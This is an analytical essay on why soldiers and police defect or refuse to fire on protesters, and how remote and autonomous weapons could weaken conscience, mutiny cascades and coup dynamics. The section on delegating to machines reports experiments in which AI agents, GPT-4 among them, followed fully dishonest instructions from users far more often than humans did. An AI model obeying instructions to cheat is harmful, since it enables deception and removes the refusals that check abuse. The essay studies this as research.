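Researchers almost never see a soldier who has only one motive. A policeman who lets marchers walk past him may pity them, recognise one of them, fear prosecution, or expect a new government soon, and an observer can't tell which from his behaviour. His own account may not help, because he has reason to say that his radio failed while the ruler is in power, and to say that he could never have hurt innocent people once the ruler has gone.

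Nepstad's *Civil Resistance and Military Dynamics*, a presentation on the Arab Spring, lists the moral cost of staying loyal separately from the political cost and the cost in honour. But its main example of a high moral cost is a soldier from a subordinate ethnic group who must repress his own people, which again mixes conscience with social ties.

Foreign troops would make a better test, since they usually have no relatives in the crowd. In 1968, Czechoslovak civilians argued with the invading Warsaw Pact soldiers. For *Interacting with Security Forces*, a review of research on disobedience, Nennstiel (2025) looked for lessons from unarmed resistance to invaders. She found few cases, none of them recent, and even fewer with notable disobedience.

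Even a military that asks its members directly may struggle to identify conscience as a motive. Campo, a US Air Force officer who had flown Predator and Reaper drones, interviewed 111 drone crew members who had killed people remotely. More than a third (37.5 percent) had at some point opted out of flying or of a strike mission, most often citing fatigue from shift work. Only four said they had opted out because they felt uncomfortable with the killing. Two told their superiors. The other two had the flying schedule changed without saying why, so their squadrons' records would show a change of shift. A soldier facing a revolution and a firing squad would have much more reason than these crews to hide his motive.

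Defection also has strong explanations other than conscience. Nepstad (2013), in *Mutiny and nonviolence in the Arab Spring*, identified ten factors that help or hinder mutiny and proposed that two non-moral ones were particularly influential: whether troops receive economic or political benefits from the regime, and whether the international response makes the regime look fragile to them.

### Peaceful crowds and orders to shoot

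A soldier can guard a ministry during a protest without much moral difficulty, but if he is ordered to fire live rounds into the crowd, he can no longer tell himself that he is only keeping the peace. Researchers therefore expect refusals to cluster around such orders and to be more common when the crowd is peaceful. The soldier then can't use his usual justifications that he is defending himself or his comrades and that the protesters are dangerous.

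Governments often try to supply those justifications in advance. As Nennstiel describes, they may tell their forces that a movement is violent, or that foreign agents or a narrow interest group are behind it, even when this is false. Protesters then try to correct the story by talking to soldiers in the street, handing out leaflets or presenting themselves as ordinary citizens. Serbian activists in 1999 and 2000 used their arrests to talk to police in the cells. Some Ukrainian protesters in 2004 appealed to the forces' professionalism by reminding them that the law forbade deliberate violence against civilians. In Belarus in 2020 and Myanmar in 2021, movements reached middle- and lower-ranking soldiers through encrypted messaging.

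Peaceful behaviour by protesters also makes restraint safer for soldiers. A soldier who lowers his rifle in front of people throwing petrol bombs may burn to death, but if they are sitting on the ground he risks only his sergeant's anger. Soldiers can therefore hold back without any moral objection to shooting, which makes the best statistical evidence harder to interpret.

Gates, Dahl and Nygård (2016) wrote in *Standing Idly by during the Revolution* that nonviolent tactics were much more likely than violent ones to lead to defection. Two of the three narrowed this claim in the 2025 article on forms of disloyalty. Dahl and colleagues still linked nonviolence to large-scale defection, but only in the form of shirking, criticism and withdrawal of support, while desertion and side-switching were more common in violent campaigns.

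This is roughly what one would expect if conscience mattered. A soldier or police officer who objects to hurting peaceful people can satisfy that objection by refusing to take part, without fleeing or fighting for anyone else. In a violent campaign, staying at his post endangers his own life, and an armed opposition may offer him somewhere to go.

The article, however, explains the finding by the consequences security forces face for repressing a peaceful crowd, which may include shame at home or the risk of prosecution as well as guilt. Shirking is also less dangerous when nobody is attacking. The finding is therefore good evidence that nonviolence changes how security forces defect, but much weaker evidence that it does so through their consciences.

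### Whether distance weakens reluctance

Dave Grossman, who has written on the psychology of combat, argued that killing becomes easier the farther the killer is from the victim. He wrote that dropping bombs from 20,000 feet or firing artillery from two miles was not psychologically difficult at all, and that there was no sign of anyone refusing. If he is right, remote operation would remove most of the restraint that conscience provides, even though a person would still decide on every shot.

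The psychologist Abraham Rutchick and his colleagues tested the idea with ladybugs, in an experiment that Pacific Standard's *Physical Remoteness Makes Killing Easier* describes. They told 317 university students that the study involved a machine for killing insects, and an assistant demonstrated how a conveyor belt dropped ladybugs into a grinder. Each student then received ten ladybugs in clear capsules, with instructions to kill at least two and permission to kill all ten. Some students sat two feet from the machine. Others worked from a different room and watched and listened over a video link, and half of these believed that the machine was in a laboratory on the other side of the country. (The grinder was a fake, and no ladybugs died.)

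Students in the same room as the machine killed fewer ladybugs than those who worked remotely, even though the remote students had live picture and sound. All the students used the same machine, so the experiment isolated the effect of being present. Among the remote students, believing that the machine was far away made no significant difference, and Rutchick and his colleagues concluded that psychological remoteness mattered more than physical distance. If the result carries over to killing people, a ruler would gain little by moving his drone operators to another province instead of keeping them in a van around the corner from the square.

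That is a big assumption, because killing a person is very different from killing an insect. The students also had to kill at least two ladybugs, so the experiment measured how far people went after agreeing to start. It did not measure whether they would refuse to start, as a soldier might refuse to fire the first shot.

Campo thought his evidence about people contradicted Grossman. Besides the four who opted out of strikes, four disliked the killing but took part out of duty or to avoid letting their squadron down. A psychologist at one drone wing told him that ten crew members had come off flight duties in four years because they were averse to killing. Twenty-two of the 111 described occasions when commanders directed them to strike but they held back because something felt wrong about the target or its surroundings. They questioned the plan and recommended or demanded a different one.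 All 22 believed that obeying at once would almost certainly have caused unintended deaths.

That refutes the claim that nobody refuses at a distance, but it doesn't show that distance has no effect, because Campo had no comparison group of riflemen. His sample probably understates refusal, since he interviewed only people who had already killed, which left out anyone whose conscience had kept them from ever firing. But the 22 accounts may overstate it, because they come from crew members describing their own good judgement to a fellow officer. The US military also did not want to kill bystanders by mistake, so crews that raised doubts were helping their commanders rather than defying them. A ruler who wanted to kill people in a square would regard the same hesitation as disobedience.

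### What upsets drone crews

Distress after a strike is easier to measure than refusal, and it can at least show whether people who kill remotely regard those on the screen as people. Sanderlin, in *Psychiatric Issues in Drone Operators*, reports that 88 percent of operators had watched targets die on live video and 54 percent had watched civilians die. *The Distance Paradox*, a study of British Reaper crews, discusses how this visual closeness might lead distant crews to see their targets as human again.

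Comparisons of drone operators' mental health with that of other personnel give mixed results. *Drone Personnel* (2017) cites one study that found no significant difference in mental illness diagnoses between 709 US drone pilots and pilots of manned aircraft, and another that found 5 percent of drone pilots at high risk of post-traumatic stress disorder (PTSD), compared with 1 percent of other pilots. Xue, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Application of unmanned aerial vehicles in modern battlefields*, cite a rate of 8.2 percent over two years among US Army drone operators, compared with 10 to 18 percent among deployed combat troops. The US government still considers the question open, and Army Times' *DOD ordered to study mental health impacts among military drone pilots* (2026) reports a new order to investigate it.

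These rates are a poor measure of conscience because drone crews also work long, rotating shifts. Among the 715 US drone personnel surveyed in *Combat and operational risk factors for post-traumatic stress disorder symptom criteria* (2019), all of whom had witnessed at least one traumatic event, those who worked 51 hours or more a week had higher odds of meeting the criteria for PTSD. Stigma may also distort the rates. *A Playstation Mentality to Killing* (2024), which draws on interviews with scholars, a therapist and military personnel, suggests that colleagues are more likely to look down on such problems when the sufferer was far from the battlefield.

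The events that cause distress are more informative than the overall rates. In the 2019 survey, the risk of PTSD rose with how many times people had seen enemy forces kill bystanders or had felt partly responsible for a bystander's injury or death. *A Model of Moral Injury Antecedents in U.S. Air Force RPA Personnel* (Colon Rivera, Tett and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of about 370 people who worked with remotely piloted aircraft. It measured moral injury, which is lasting harm from doing, witnessing or suffering something that violates one's sense of right and wrong. Events that involved non-combatants or a feeling of responsibility had an especially strong effect on moral injury, particularly on distress at what people had witnessed.

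Campo's interviews fit this pattern. Actual or near harm to unintended victims, along with danger to friendly troops, produced the highest rates of psychological response. Neither high-definition video nor following a target for a long time before killing him made a measurable difference. The crews' beliefs about the victims seem to have mattered more than how clearly or for how long they saw them. This is what we would expect if conscience is a reluctance to harm people who don't deserve it, and it suggests that an operator who knew he was firing on peaceful citizens would be much more reluctant than one who thought he was killing insurgents.

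Distress nevertheless protects protesters much less than refusal does, because it usually comes after the shot. A security force could also limit distress by having crews socialise after missions and by selecting operators by background. Crew members in squadrons that did not usually socialise after missions were over three times as likely to report a negative emotional response to their first strike. Former fighter and bomber pilots never reported negative reactions that Campo classed as cognitive, such as wanting to leave the job, but 12 percent of sensor operators, who work the cameras beside the pilots, did.

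### Giving the dirty work to a machine

Under remote operation, a person still pulls the trigger. With further automation, that person would instead give instructions, and a machine would replace the subordinate who received them. The closest experimental evidence on both changes concerns cheating for money. Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues (2025) ran 13 experiments, published in *Nature* as *Delegation to Artificial Intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour*. They reasoned that dishonesty causes moral discomfort because people dislike seeing themselves as cheats, and that a person can avoid some of this discomfort by giving a vague instruction to a machine, which has no such discomfort.

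In the first experiments, participants watched ten rolls of a die in private and earned one cent for each point reported, so they could gain by lying. When they reported the rolls themselves, about 95 percent were honest. When they had to tell a machine which number to report for each roll, about 75 percent were. When they chose a set of example reports to train the machine, about half were honest. When they only had to set a dial somewhere between "maximize accuracy" and "maximize profit", about 15 percent were. The result was similar when participants could choose whether to delegate.

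The drop from 75 to 15 percent is the most relevant to repression. In both conditions a machine did the reporting, but only the written rules required people to spell out the lie. An officer who orders a platoon to shoot the people in the front row also has to spell out the killing. If he could instead tell a system to clear the square by midnight and prioritize speed, he might find it easier not to think about how it would do so.

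Köbis and colleagues then looked at the agents who receive instructions. They asked 390 people to write orders in ordinary language for a human and for an AI model, and recruited another 975 people to act as the human agents, with a bonus for doing what the writer wanted. A second version used a tax game, in which participants could under-report their earnings and so reduce a payment to the Red Cross. The Max Planck Institute for Human Development's *Delegation to Artificial Intelligence can increase dishonest behavior*, a summary of the research, gives these rates of obedience to fully dishonest instructions:

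| Task | Human agents | AI agent (GPT-4) |
|---|---|---|
| Die rolls | 42% | 93% |
| Tax game | 26% | 61% |

Both kinds of agent followed honest instructions more than 96 percent of the time, so the people weren't just careless or contrary. Many gave up a bonus in order not to cheat for somebody else. Three other models from 2024 also obeyed most of the dishonest instructions. Warnings reduced their obedience, most effectively when the researchers added an explicit ban on misreporting to the end of the user's instructions, but a ruler would have no reason to add one. (Developers can also train models to refuse, and newer models may behave differently from those in the study.)

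When people wrote instructions in ordinary language, they did not clearly ask machines to cheat more than they asked other people to in the die-roll task, and they asked for only slightly more cheating in the tax game. Most of the additional cheating would come from the machine's obedience, or from an interface that lets the person in charge stay vague. By analogy, automation could lead to more killing without making rulers any crueller, because fewer of their cruel orders would be refused.

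The analogy is loose, because the stakes were a few cents, the victim was at most a charity, and nobody threatened the human agents with prison. Killing is far worse than lying, so more people might refuse an order to kill. But armies select and train people to kill, punish those who refuse, and tell soldiers that the victims deserve it, which should make refusal rarer. Nobody can say which effect is larger, so it would be a mistake to apply the 42 and 93 percent to soldiers and armed robots. Still, replacing an agent who sometimes refuses for moral reasons with one that has no such reasons probably makes obedience more common here too.

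### One order, three kinds of force

Suppose 50,000 people are sitting peacefully in a capital's main square, and the president wants it empty by midnight, however many die. How much conscience can interfere depends on who has to decide to harm someone and what that person sees.

If a government uses soldiers to fire on a crowd, it needs many people to cooperate. A general must agree to the order, although he may see only a report. A colonel and several captains, some of whom can hear the crowd, must pass it on. Several hundred soldiers must then each decide whether to aim at people. They can see faces and hear pleading, and they see what the first shot did before they fire a second. A soldier with doubts can aim high, and his sergeant may not notice in the noise. If the government has told the soldiers that the crowd is full of armed extremists, they can see for themselves whether that is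 true.

With remotely operated drones, perhaps twenty operators decide on each shot from a building elsewhere in the city. They may have an excellent view, but only through the camera and its software. The government cannot easily hide from troops at the scene that a crowd is peaceful, but it could have the drone software draw a red box marked "armed" around a man with an umbrella. Drone crews seem to react more to what they believe about their victims than to the sharpness of the picture, so false labels might suppress operators' moral objections more effectively than a blurred image would.

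An operator can still refuse by not firing, or claim that he has no clear target, but the system records what he saw and did, so either is harder to disguise than deliberately aiming too high. He also knows that a colleague can take over his controls. One of Campo's interviewees said, "If I don't do it, somebody else will have to." Someone who thinks this way can still dislike killing and carry on, because he believes that refusing would save nobody.

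Under full autonomy, an officer draws a boundary on a map, enters a time, and selects a rule from a menu, such as firing on anyone still inside. After that time, no person decides whether any particular protester lives. The engineers who wrote the targeting software may have finished it a year earlier, believing it would guard a border. The crowd's peaceful behaviour affects the shooting only if the rule refers to it. A rule that allowed fire only at people with weapons would make a peaceful crowd safer than it would be in front of frightened conscripts, but the president in this scenario has no reason to choose that rule.

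Conscience could still influence the officer who draws the boundary on the map. He knows how many people are in the square, and he can't tell himself, as one rifleman among hundreds can, that somebody else's bullets did the killing. This might make him more reluctant than any single soldier. But the president needs only one such officer, so he can pick a man without scruples or, if he can't find one, learn to draw the boundary himself.

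Conscience would therefore lose nearly all its force at the moment of killing under full autonomy. It would probably also lose much of its force under remote operation, mainly because a ruler can deceive or replace operators, and less because distance makes them indifferent. Protesters' nonviolence would also become a weaker predictor of shirking. It would weaken less as a predictor of criticism and withdrawal of support, since generals and officials could still be appalled at the killing of peaceful people.

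### How much there is to lose

One could object that conscience has seldom stopped human forces from committing atrocities throughout history. Of the 40 armies that Croissant and colleagues studied, 19 repressed mostly peaceful movements. Almost none of Campo's interviewees had ever opted out of a strike because of the killing. In the die-roll task, 42 percent of people cheated when a stranger told them to, for a small bonus and without being threatened. Human troops also commit cruelties that nobody ordered, out of fear or revenge, and a machine would not.

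Much of this is true, and it counts against treating conscience as a dependable barrier that automation would remove. Where elite units are already willing to shoot, as Assad's were, replacing them with machines would remove little moral restraint and might spare people some of the brutality that soldiers commit without orders.

But conscience can matter without stopping most atrocities. Governments tell their soldiers that peaceful protesters are violent or foreign-backed, which they would have little reason to do if the soldiers would shoot anyone they were told to. These lies suggest that rulers see conscience as an obstacle, even though they often get around it. Conscience may also matter most in combination with other motives. A soldier who is already badly paid and unsure that the ruler will last may need only a little pity to refuse to fire. If conscience was decisive in one in five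 of the 21 defections among the forty uprisings, it helped to decide about four of them. Nobody knows the real share, and it may be lower, since the armies that defected had other reasons too.

Protesters would have to adapt even if that share is small. Nennstiel already advises civilian resisters not to depend on disobedience among the forces sent against them, and notes that movements can also reduce their participants' exposure to violence or try to dissuade the authorities from ordering a crackdown. Protesters have also been able to talk to the armed personnel facing them, which they could no longer do against a fully automated force.

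## Coordination among officers and soldiers

A soldier may want to hold fire out of pity, or because his cousin is in the crowd, but he also has to consider what will happen to him afterwards, which depends mostly on what other soldiers do. If his company alone refuses and the ruler stays in power, he can expect prison or a firing squad. If most of the army refuses, the ruler will probably fall, and nobody will be left to punish the soldier. Obeying is risky too, since a new government may prosecute the men who fired.

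A little algebra makes the comparison exact. Let p be the probability that the ruler falls, D the harm to the soldier if he defects and the ruler survives, and L the harm to him if he obeys and the ruler falls. If he cares only about his own safety, he should defect when pL is greater than (1 − p)D, which is the same as

p > D/(D + L).

If a soldier thinks a firing squad for defecting is four times as bad as a trial under the next government, he should defect only when he puts the ruler's chance of falling above 80 percent. Pity for the crowd or ties to it would make him act sooner. Each unit that defects raises the ruler's chance of falling, so every unit has a reason to wait for others to move first, and an army can go on shooting even when almost everyone in it would like to stop. *Jumping on the Bandwagon* (Dworschak 2020) describes the opposite case, in which soldiers come to believe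 that the government will lose and the risk of defection surges.

### The appearance of winning

Much of the evidence that soldiers reason this way comes from coups. For *Seizing Power*, Singh (2014) assembled data on 471 coup attempts between 1950 and 2000, about half of which failed, and drew on 300 hours of interviews with coup participants. He thinks officers mostly try to work out which side is going to win, and join it. According to *When the world's at stake*, a review in War on the Rocks, he rejects the ideas that a coup is a kind of battle, which the stronger side wins, or a violent election, in which officers back the faction whose politics they share.

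Game theorists call this a coordination game, because each player does best by doing what the others do. Plotters therefore try to control what officers believe about one another. A review in Australian Outlook describes a tactic Singh calls "making a fact", in which plotters bluff senior officers into believing that most of the army has already joined them. Officers who don't want to be on the losing side then join, which makes the claim true. Singh also found that coups led by higher-ranking officers succeeded more often, which fits his theory because a general who says the army is behind him is easier to believe than a sergeant.

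The correlation with rank may have another cause, though. Capozza (2026), in *When Coups Win*, points out that plotters choose when to act, and do so as soon as their prospects justify the risk of hanging. In his model, we can learn from success rates what odds plotters will accept, but very little about the regimes they attack. Generals may succeed more often partly because they have more to lose and wait for better odds.

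A mutiny, in which soldiers revolt together without trying to take over the state, needs less organisation than a coup. Dworschak notes that someone has to orchestrate a coup and direct it at the centre of power, whereas individuals can defect on their own, and defections often happen far from the capital. A mutiny can even spread without a leader if each unit copies units that have already mutinied.

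### Ten units and one machine

*Threshold Models of Collective Behavior* (Granovetter 1978) provides the standard model of this kind of spread. A person's threshold is the number or proportion of others who must act before he does, because only then do the advantages of acting begin to outweigh the disadvantages for him. Granovetter's main example was a riot, in which the chance of arrest falls as more people join. He meant the model to cover any yes-or-no choice that depends on how many others have made it, from going on strike to walking out of a lecture.

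Suppose ten army units surround a capital, and each will defect once a certain number of the others have. These thresholds run from 0 to 9, with a different one for each unit. The unit with threshold 0 refuses to fire whatever the others do. The unit with threshold 1 sees this and joins, which is enough for the unit with threshold 2, and so on until all ten have defected.

If a machine that never defects replaces the unit with threshold 3, the first three units still defect, but the next most willing unit needs to see four defectors and sees only three. The cascade stops, and six human units that would have defected stay loyal. If the machine replaces the unit with threshold 9 instead, the other nine still defect.

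Which units the ruler automates can therefore matter more than how many. If he replaces the four most loyal units, with thresholds 6 to 9, the other six still defect, but nobody defects if he replaces only the unit with threshold 0. In practice he can't observe thresholds, and soldiers have good reason to hide them. But he will probably start with the units he trusts least, and if he has guessed right, the first few replacements will do the most to prevent a mutiny.

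The example is deliberately fragile, because every unit is needed to set off the next. A single machine can stop a mutiny only if discontent is thinly spread. In an angrier army, with two units at each threshold from 0 to 4, a ruler could replace any one unit with a machine and the other nine would still defect.

Granovetter's own version had 100 people in a square, with thresholds from 0 to 99, all of whom end up rioting. If someone with threshold 2 takes the place of the person with threshold 1, there is only one rioter. He remarked that newspapers would describe the first crowd as radicals and the second as solid citizens watching a demented troublemaker, although the two are almost identical. In general, if F(x) is the share of people whose threshold is x or less, and r(t) is the share who have acted by time t, then

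r(t + 1) = F(r(t)),

and the process stops where F(r) = r. The average threshold may reveal very little about where that is. For 100 people with normally distributed thresholds averaging 25, Granovetter found that the final number of rioters stays at about six or fewer until the standard deviation reaches roughly 12.2, and then jumps to nearly 100.

Armies with the same average loyalty could thus respond in opposite ways to the same order. This may be one reason why no single condition predicts the outcomes of the forty uprisings very well. It would also help explain why, as *Military Defection* (Dahl 2016) observes, regimes that appear extremely stable can collapse rapidly when facing a nonviolent uprising.

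The simple model leaves out communication between units. Suppose three of the ten units have thresholds 0, 1 and 2, and the other seven all have threshold 5. If the units can only watch each other, the first three defect and the other seven never do. If the seven commanders can assure one another that they will move together, all ten defect. Replacing one of those seven units with a machine would make little difference, because the remaining nine could still agree to defect. A ruler trying to prevent mutiny in such an army would do better to cut communication between the commanders.

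Introducing machines may also raise the thresholds of the remaining units. A unit considering mutiny has to worry about who might be sent to crush it, and a machine that will fire on mutineers is frightening. In the first example, a machine replaced the unit with threshold 9 without hindering the mutiny. But if its presence made each of the other nine units want one more companion before defecting, the lowest threshold would be 1, and nobody would go first.

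### Crowd size and visible splits

Large crowds affect an army's expectations before any soldier has defected. An essay in The American Prospect explains that the police and internal security agencies who handle everyday repression lack the personnel, equipment and training to suppress an uprising of several tens of thousands of people. When the army sends in tanks, everyone, including the crews, can see that routine repression has failed. Croissant and colleagues argue that sustained mass protest is itself a sign that a dictator is weak. Soldiers who draw that conclusion are usually right, since most of the rulers in the forty uprisings soon lost office.

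In the threshold model, a bigger crowd lowers the number of defectors each unit needs to see before it defects. In the ten-unit example, only three units defect when a machine replaces the one with threshold 3. If the crowd grows enough to lower every threshold above 0 by one, the unit that needed four defectors now needs three, and all nine human units defect. A large enough campaign could therefore make up for some automation.

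The size of a campaign is still hard to use as evidence about what causes defection. Large crowds frighten soldiers into changing sides, but more people also come out when they see soldiers hesitating, so a correlation between crowd size and defection would include both effects.

Machines form no expectations about who will win, so a crowd can affect them only physically, by outnumbering them or outlasting their fuel and tear gas. This may not protect the crowd for long if the ruler is willing to kill. *Personalization of Power and Mass Uprisings in Dictatorships* (Chin, Song and Wright, 2022) cites a former mercenary who served under one of Muammar Gaddafi's sons in Libya in 2011. He said that his unit would kill three or four people at the front of a crowd and the rest would run away. This is one man's account, but it suggests that a crowd's size matters much less against a force that is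 certain to shoot. Size would matter more if the ruler wanted his machines to clear the streets without a massacre.

A visible split in the army is stronger evidence of weakness than a crowd is, because it shows soldiers what others in their position have decided. Dworschak describes how the first units to defect in Tunisia in 2011 were those least able to cope with large riots. Other forces quickly joined them or stood idle.

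Soldiers also give more weight to some defectors than to others. Granovetter illustrated this kind of weighting with a man who will join a riot once half the crowd has joined, and who counts each friend twice as much as a stranger. Out of 100 people, 48 are rioting, including 15 of his 20 friends. He therefore perceives the share as 63 out of 120, or 52.5 percent, and joins even though the actual share is below his threshold. A colonel who hears that three of his academy classmates have defected may likewise overestimate how much of the army has defected.

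Automation would make early splits harder to see. Thousands of people can see a tank crew turn its gun away from a crowd, but people watching a drone hover can't tell that its operator has refused to fire. The operator's supervisor could also give the controls to someone else before any other unit heard of the refusal. The first refusal would then be much less likely to lead to a second, even if operators were as ready to refuse as infantrymen.

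### Rival forces and specialised forces

Rulers know that officers watch one another, and many arrange their forces to make a plot harder, a practice called coup-proofing. One common method is counterbalancing, in which the ruler sets up armed bodies outside the regular army to check it. Officers planning a coup must then expect a presidential guard or militia to fight them, and they can't easily recruit people under a separate command.

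The data of Croissant and colleagues give rulers little reason to rely on counterbalancing during a mass uprising. Of the forty rulers in the data, 28 had at least one agency that controlled, spied on or otherwise balanced the military. Twelve of those 28 militaries (43 percent) defended the ruler, 11 shifted their loyalty and five staged coups. Among the 12 rulers without such an agency, seven (58 percent) had their army's support. These figures don't prove that counterbalancing backfires, because the difference could easily be chance and rulers who fear their armies are the most likely to counterbalance them.

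There is good reason to think counterbalancing might backfire. In earlier work, which Dworschak summarises, Dahl found that counterbalancing made soldiers more likely to side with the opposition, and attributed this to grievances and poor monitoring. Philipp Lutscher found that defection was least likely at a moderate level of counterbalancing and more likely at either extreme.

Dworschak suspected that these studies had mixed two kinds of divided force. India has many separate forces but faces little risk of a coup. It keeps large mechanised forces to deter Pakistan and lighter, mobile ones to fight insurgents. Dworschak calls this differentiation and argues that it should make defection rarer, because specialised forces are better trained and equipped for their task and so expect to win. Soldiers who expect to win have less reason to change sides. A ruler who is counterbalancing, by contrast,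 often deliberately keeps the army weak by discouraging joint exercises and promoting officers for their loyalty.

To test this, he used an index of differentiation that rises with the number of separate forces and with how unequal they are in size, since a small force beside a large one is more likely to be a specialist than a rival. He compared the index with cases of security forces openly switching sides in 144 campaigns between 1981 and 2006. When a country's coup risk was near the bottom of the scale, the predicted probability of such a defection in a year of conflict fell from 76 percent with a single force to 14 percent with medium differentiation. When coup risk was high, differentiation probably made defection more likely.

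The direction of this result is more credible than its size. Defections occurred in only 22 percent of the campaign-years with data, so 76 percent is a projection for an unusual kind of country. At a typical level of coup risk, his coefficients imply that the same increase in differentiation would still cut the odds of defection by almost three-quarters. Leaving out India, which has the most extreme values in the data, weakens the finding slightly.

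Tunisia has had both arrangements. Under Habib Bourguiba, the army was well funded and trained with joint exercises, and separate police forces dealt with unrest first. Soldiers resented having to help put down the revolts of 1978 and 1984, but there were no accounts of insubordination. His successor, Ben Ali, kept the army small and poorly funded, and it deserted him in 2011.

Some coup-proofing does produce forces that will shoot. Chin and colleagues studied what they call personalised security forces, whose commanders owe their positions to the ruler personally and would lose if he fell. After the 1991 uprisings in Iraq, for instance, Saddam Hussein created a Special Republican Guard under his younger son and filled it with Sunnis from loyal tribes and his home town. Chin and colleagues expected such forces to discourage uprisings and to repress those that occurred, and their results supported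 this. A coup is also harder to coordinate when all units know that some are certain to stay loyal, and know that the others know it too.

An automated force could serve the same purpose. A ruler could convince the rest of the army that it was certain to stay loyal without giving it privileges or shielding it from the crowd's influence. If it was also good at dispersing protests, soldiers elsewhere would expect the ruler to win, which is the advantage Dworschak finds in specialised forces. But the remaining soldiers could resent the machines as much as they would a privileged guard. A ruler who paid for the machines by neglecting the army would repeat Ben Ali's mistake, though he would have a better chance of staying in power.

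### Standing aside and seizing power

Paine (2022), in *Reframing the Guardianship Dilemma*, builds a theory on the difference between a coup and a loyalty shift, in which the army merely lets the ruler fall. Earlier theories held that a ruler will risk a coup by a competent army if he needs that army against a strong mass movement. Paine objects that a competent army may not save him, because it often survives a change of regime intact. Only a radical movement that threatens the existence of all the regime's elites would make such an army loyal.

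A ruler's earlier choices may affect whether a disloyal army stages a coup or defects without seizing power. Neu (2021) examined civil resistance campaigns against authoritarian governments from 1950 to 2011. Some dictators had come to power with the army's help and later replaced their military supporters with a civilian party. These dictators were more likely to face a coup during an uprising, because the army had lost power and still had the means to take it back. Others had taken personal control of the security services by choosing commanders for loyalty and favouring forces such as a presidential guard. Their armies were also resentful, but they were divided and closely watched, so they tended to defect without seizing power.

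Her examples are Mali, where officers overthrew Moussa Traoré in 1991, and Benin, where the army supported a national conference in 1990 that sought to strip Mathieu Kérékou of power. (Croissant and colleagues list Mali as a case of repression because they record the army's first response.) Coup-proofing can evidently prevent coups and still leave a ruler without defenders.

Even a loyal army benefits when the ruler depends on it. In *Contracting on Violence*, Svolik (2013) starts from the fact that only the military can defeat a mass, organised and potentially violent opposition. The army uses this position to demand more independence and a say in policy, and threatens to intervene if the government breaks the resulting bargain. His model predicts that military intervention is most likely when the mass threat is intermediate, and his data support this. A ruler who seldom needs soldiers can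 keep them weak, while one who constantly needs them has to give them what they want. Between those extremes, he may refuse demands that the army is strong enough to enforce.

McMahon and Slantchev (2015) argue in *The Guardianship Dilemma* that a stronger threat from outside the regime can make officers more loyal, because officers who overthrow the government must then defeat its enemies themselves. The two theories are compatible, since an army may demand more from a ruler in danger and still not want to replace him.

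### Mass mutiny under automation

If machines could hold the capital on their own, the ruler's survival would no longer depend on how many soldiers defect. In the algebra above, a soldier who fears a firing squad defects only when p exceeds 80 percent. If the machines kept p at 10 percent however many infantrymen refused orders, he would never defect. Crowd size and open splits would still affect how soldiers felt, but neither would make it safe to defect.

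Automated enforcement would weaken passive refusal most. Staying in barracks, as the East German and Czechoslovak armies did in 1989, helps to bring down a government only if no other force can clear the streets. To have the same effect against an automated force, soldiers would have to attack it or the people who controlled it, which is more dangerous than staying in barracks and takes far more planning. Some armies could still manage it, particularly if they kept tanks and aircraft to defend the border, but their mutiny would have to come close to a civil war.

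Mass mutiny might come more suddenly than before in one case, where soldiers obey mainly because they believe the machines will win. A public failure of the machines would then change all their calculations at once, and no unit would need to wait for another to go first. Until then, the army might look completely loyal, and its past obedience would not help predict its behavior afterwards.

Predictors that work by making mass refusal seem safe would lose most of their force under full autonomy. Under remote operation they could still affect the operators, though spare operators would again protect the ruler against refusals.

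### Palace coups under automation

Automated enforcement reduces the number of people needed to control a force, which makes mass mutiny harder but could make a coup by a few insiders easier. A plotter risks exposure each time he approaches an officer. Suppose each person he approaches has a 5 percent chance of informing on him. The chance that nobody informs is about 13 percent if he must recruit 40 people, but about 81 percent if control of an automated force requires only four.

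Capozza's model supports the idea that a small group can be enough to carry out a coup. In it, a participant's weight comes from arms, command and proximity to power, and numbers by themselves add nothing. A few people controlling an automated force inside the presidential compound would have all three. They would also have less need to bluff. The plotters Singh describes have to persuade officers that the army has already changed sides, whereas people who could redirect the machines might win before most officers heard that a coup was under way.

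A small group is also easier to watch. The ruler could monitor four people's calls and movements far more closely than those of 40 officers, and require several of them to approve any order. But in the example, each person's chance of exposing the plot would have to rise from 5 to about 40 percent before the small plot was as risky as the large one. A determined police state might achieve that. The ruler could also try to keep sole control, but he would still depend on the people who built and maintained the system.

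An army that the ruler no longer needed against crowds would probably lose much of the bargaining power that Svolik describes, and the commanders of the machines would gain it. In the model that Dragu and Przeworski present in *Preventive Repression*, specialised agencies that stop opponents from organising can also exert political influence and increase their own share of the benefits of power at the ruler's expense. The chief of an automated surveillance system could presumably do the same.

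Automation may also weaken a restraint on coups that McMahon and Slantchev identify. Officers who stage a coup during an uprising now have to face the protesters with an army that the coup has just disrupted, so a stronger crowd discourages them. If they captured an automated force intact, they could use it against the protesters immediately, and the strength of the crowd would deter them less.

Commanders could also be disloyal in Paine's other sense, by letting the ruler fall. A commander could leave the machines parked and claim a technical fault. If the next government would need his skills to run the same equipment, he would have little reason to save the ruler, much like Paine's competent army. He would have a strong reason to keep defending the ruler if he had already used the machines to kill protesters, and his pay might also give him one.

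Predictors of palace coups would mostly still hold, but would apply to fewer people. A plotter's rank and connections should matter at least as much as they do now. A ruler could counterbalance by putting separate automated forces under separate controllers, who would have to watch one another as rival commanders do today. Automation could make him safer from his army as a whole but more vulnerable to the people closest to him. The net effect on his survival would depend on how many people could control the machines without him, which no existing dataset measures.

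## Pay, privileges and fear of prosecution

The few people in command of an automated force would consider their salaries, property and perhaps past crimes when deciding whether to save the ruler, as officers do now. These motives affect different people. Ordinary soldiers depend on wages, food and equipment. Senior officers may also run companies and have a say in policy. Anyone who has tortured prisoners or shot protesters may fear a trial under the next government, however well the present one pays him. Researchers nonetheless often treat these motives together as material interests. Nepstad, for example, combines all the economic and political benefits that troops receive into one factor.

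### Soldiers' pay

When underpaid soldiers rebel, they usually want their money rather than a new ruler. In Côte d'Ivoire in 2017, soldiers mutinied repeatedly over unpaid bonuses until the government promised about 8,500 of them the equivalent of $19,000 each, in a country where annual output per person was about $1,400. They had no reason to remove the president because they needed someone to pay them.

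*Foreign Legionnaires and Military Mutinies* (Escribà-Folch, Faulkner and Mehrl, 2025) cites a count of 474 mutinies between 1946 and 2018 and reports that ordinary soldiers led most of them, typically over pay, promotion, corruption or poor equipment. A link between low pay and mutiny therefore wouldn't show that badly paid soldiers are less willing to shoot at a crowd.

Even the link between spending per soldier and mutiny is uncertain. Earlier cross-national studies found fewer mutinies where governments spent more per soldier. But when Escribà-Folch and colleagues analysed about 8,000 country-years between 1948 and 2015, spending per soldier made almost no difference once they controlled for regime type, economic growth, conflict and other factors. Mass protest mattered more, and was associated with a rise of about 2.5 percentage points in the probability of a mutiny that year, compared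 with an average probability of about 3.4 percent.

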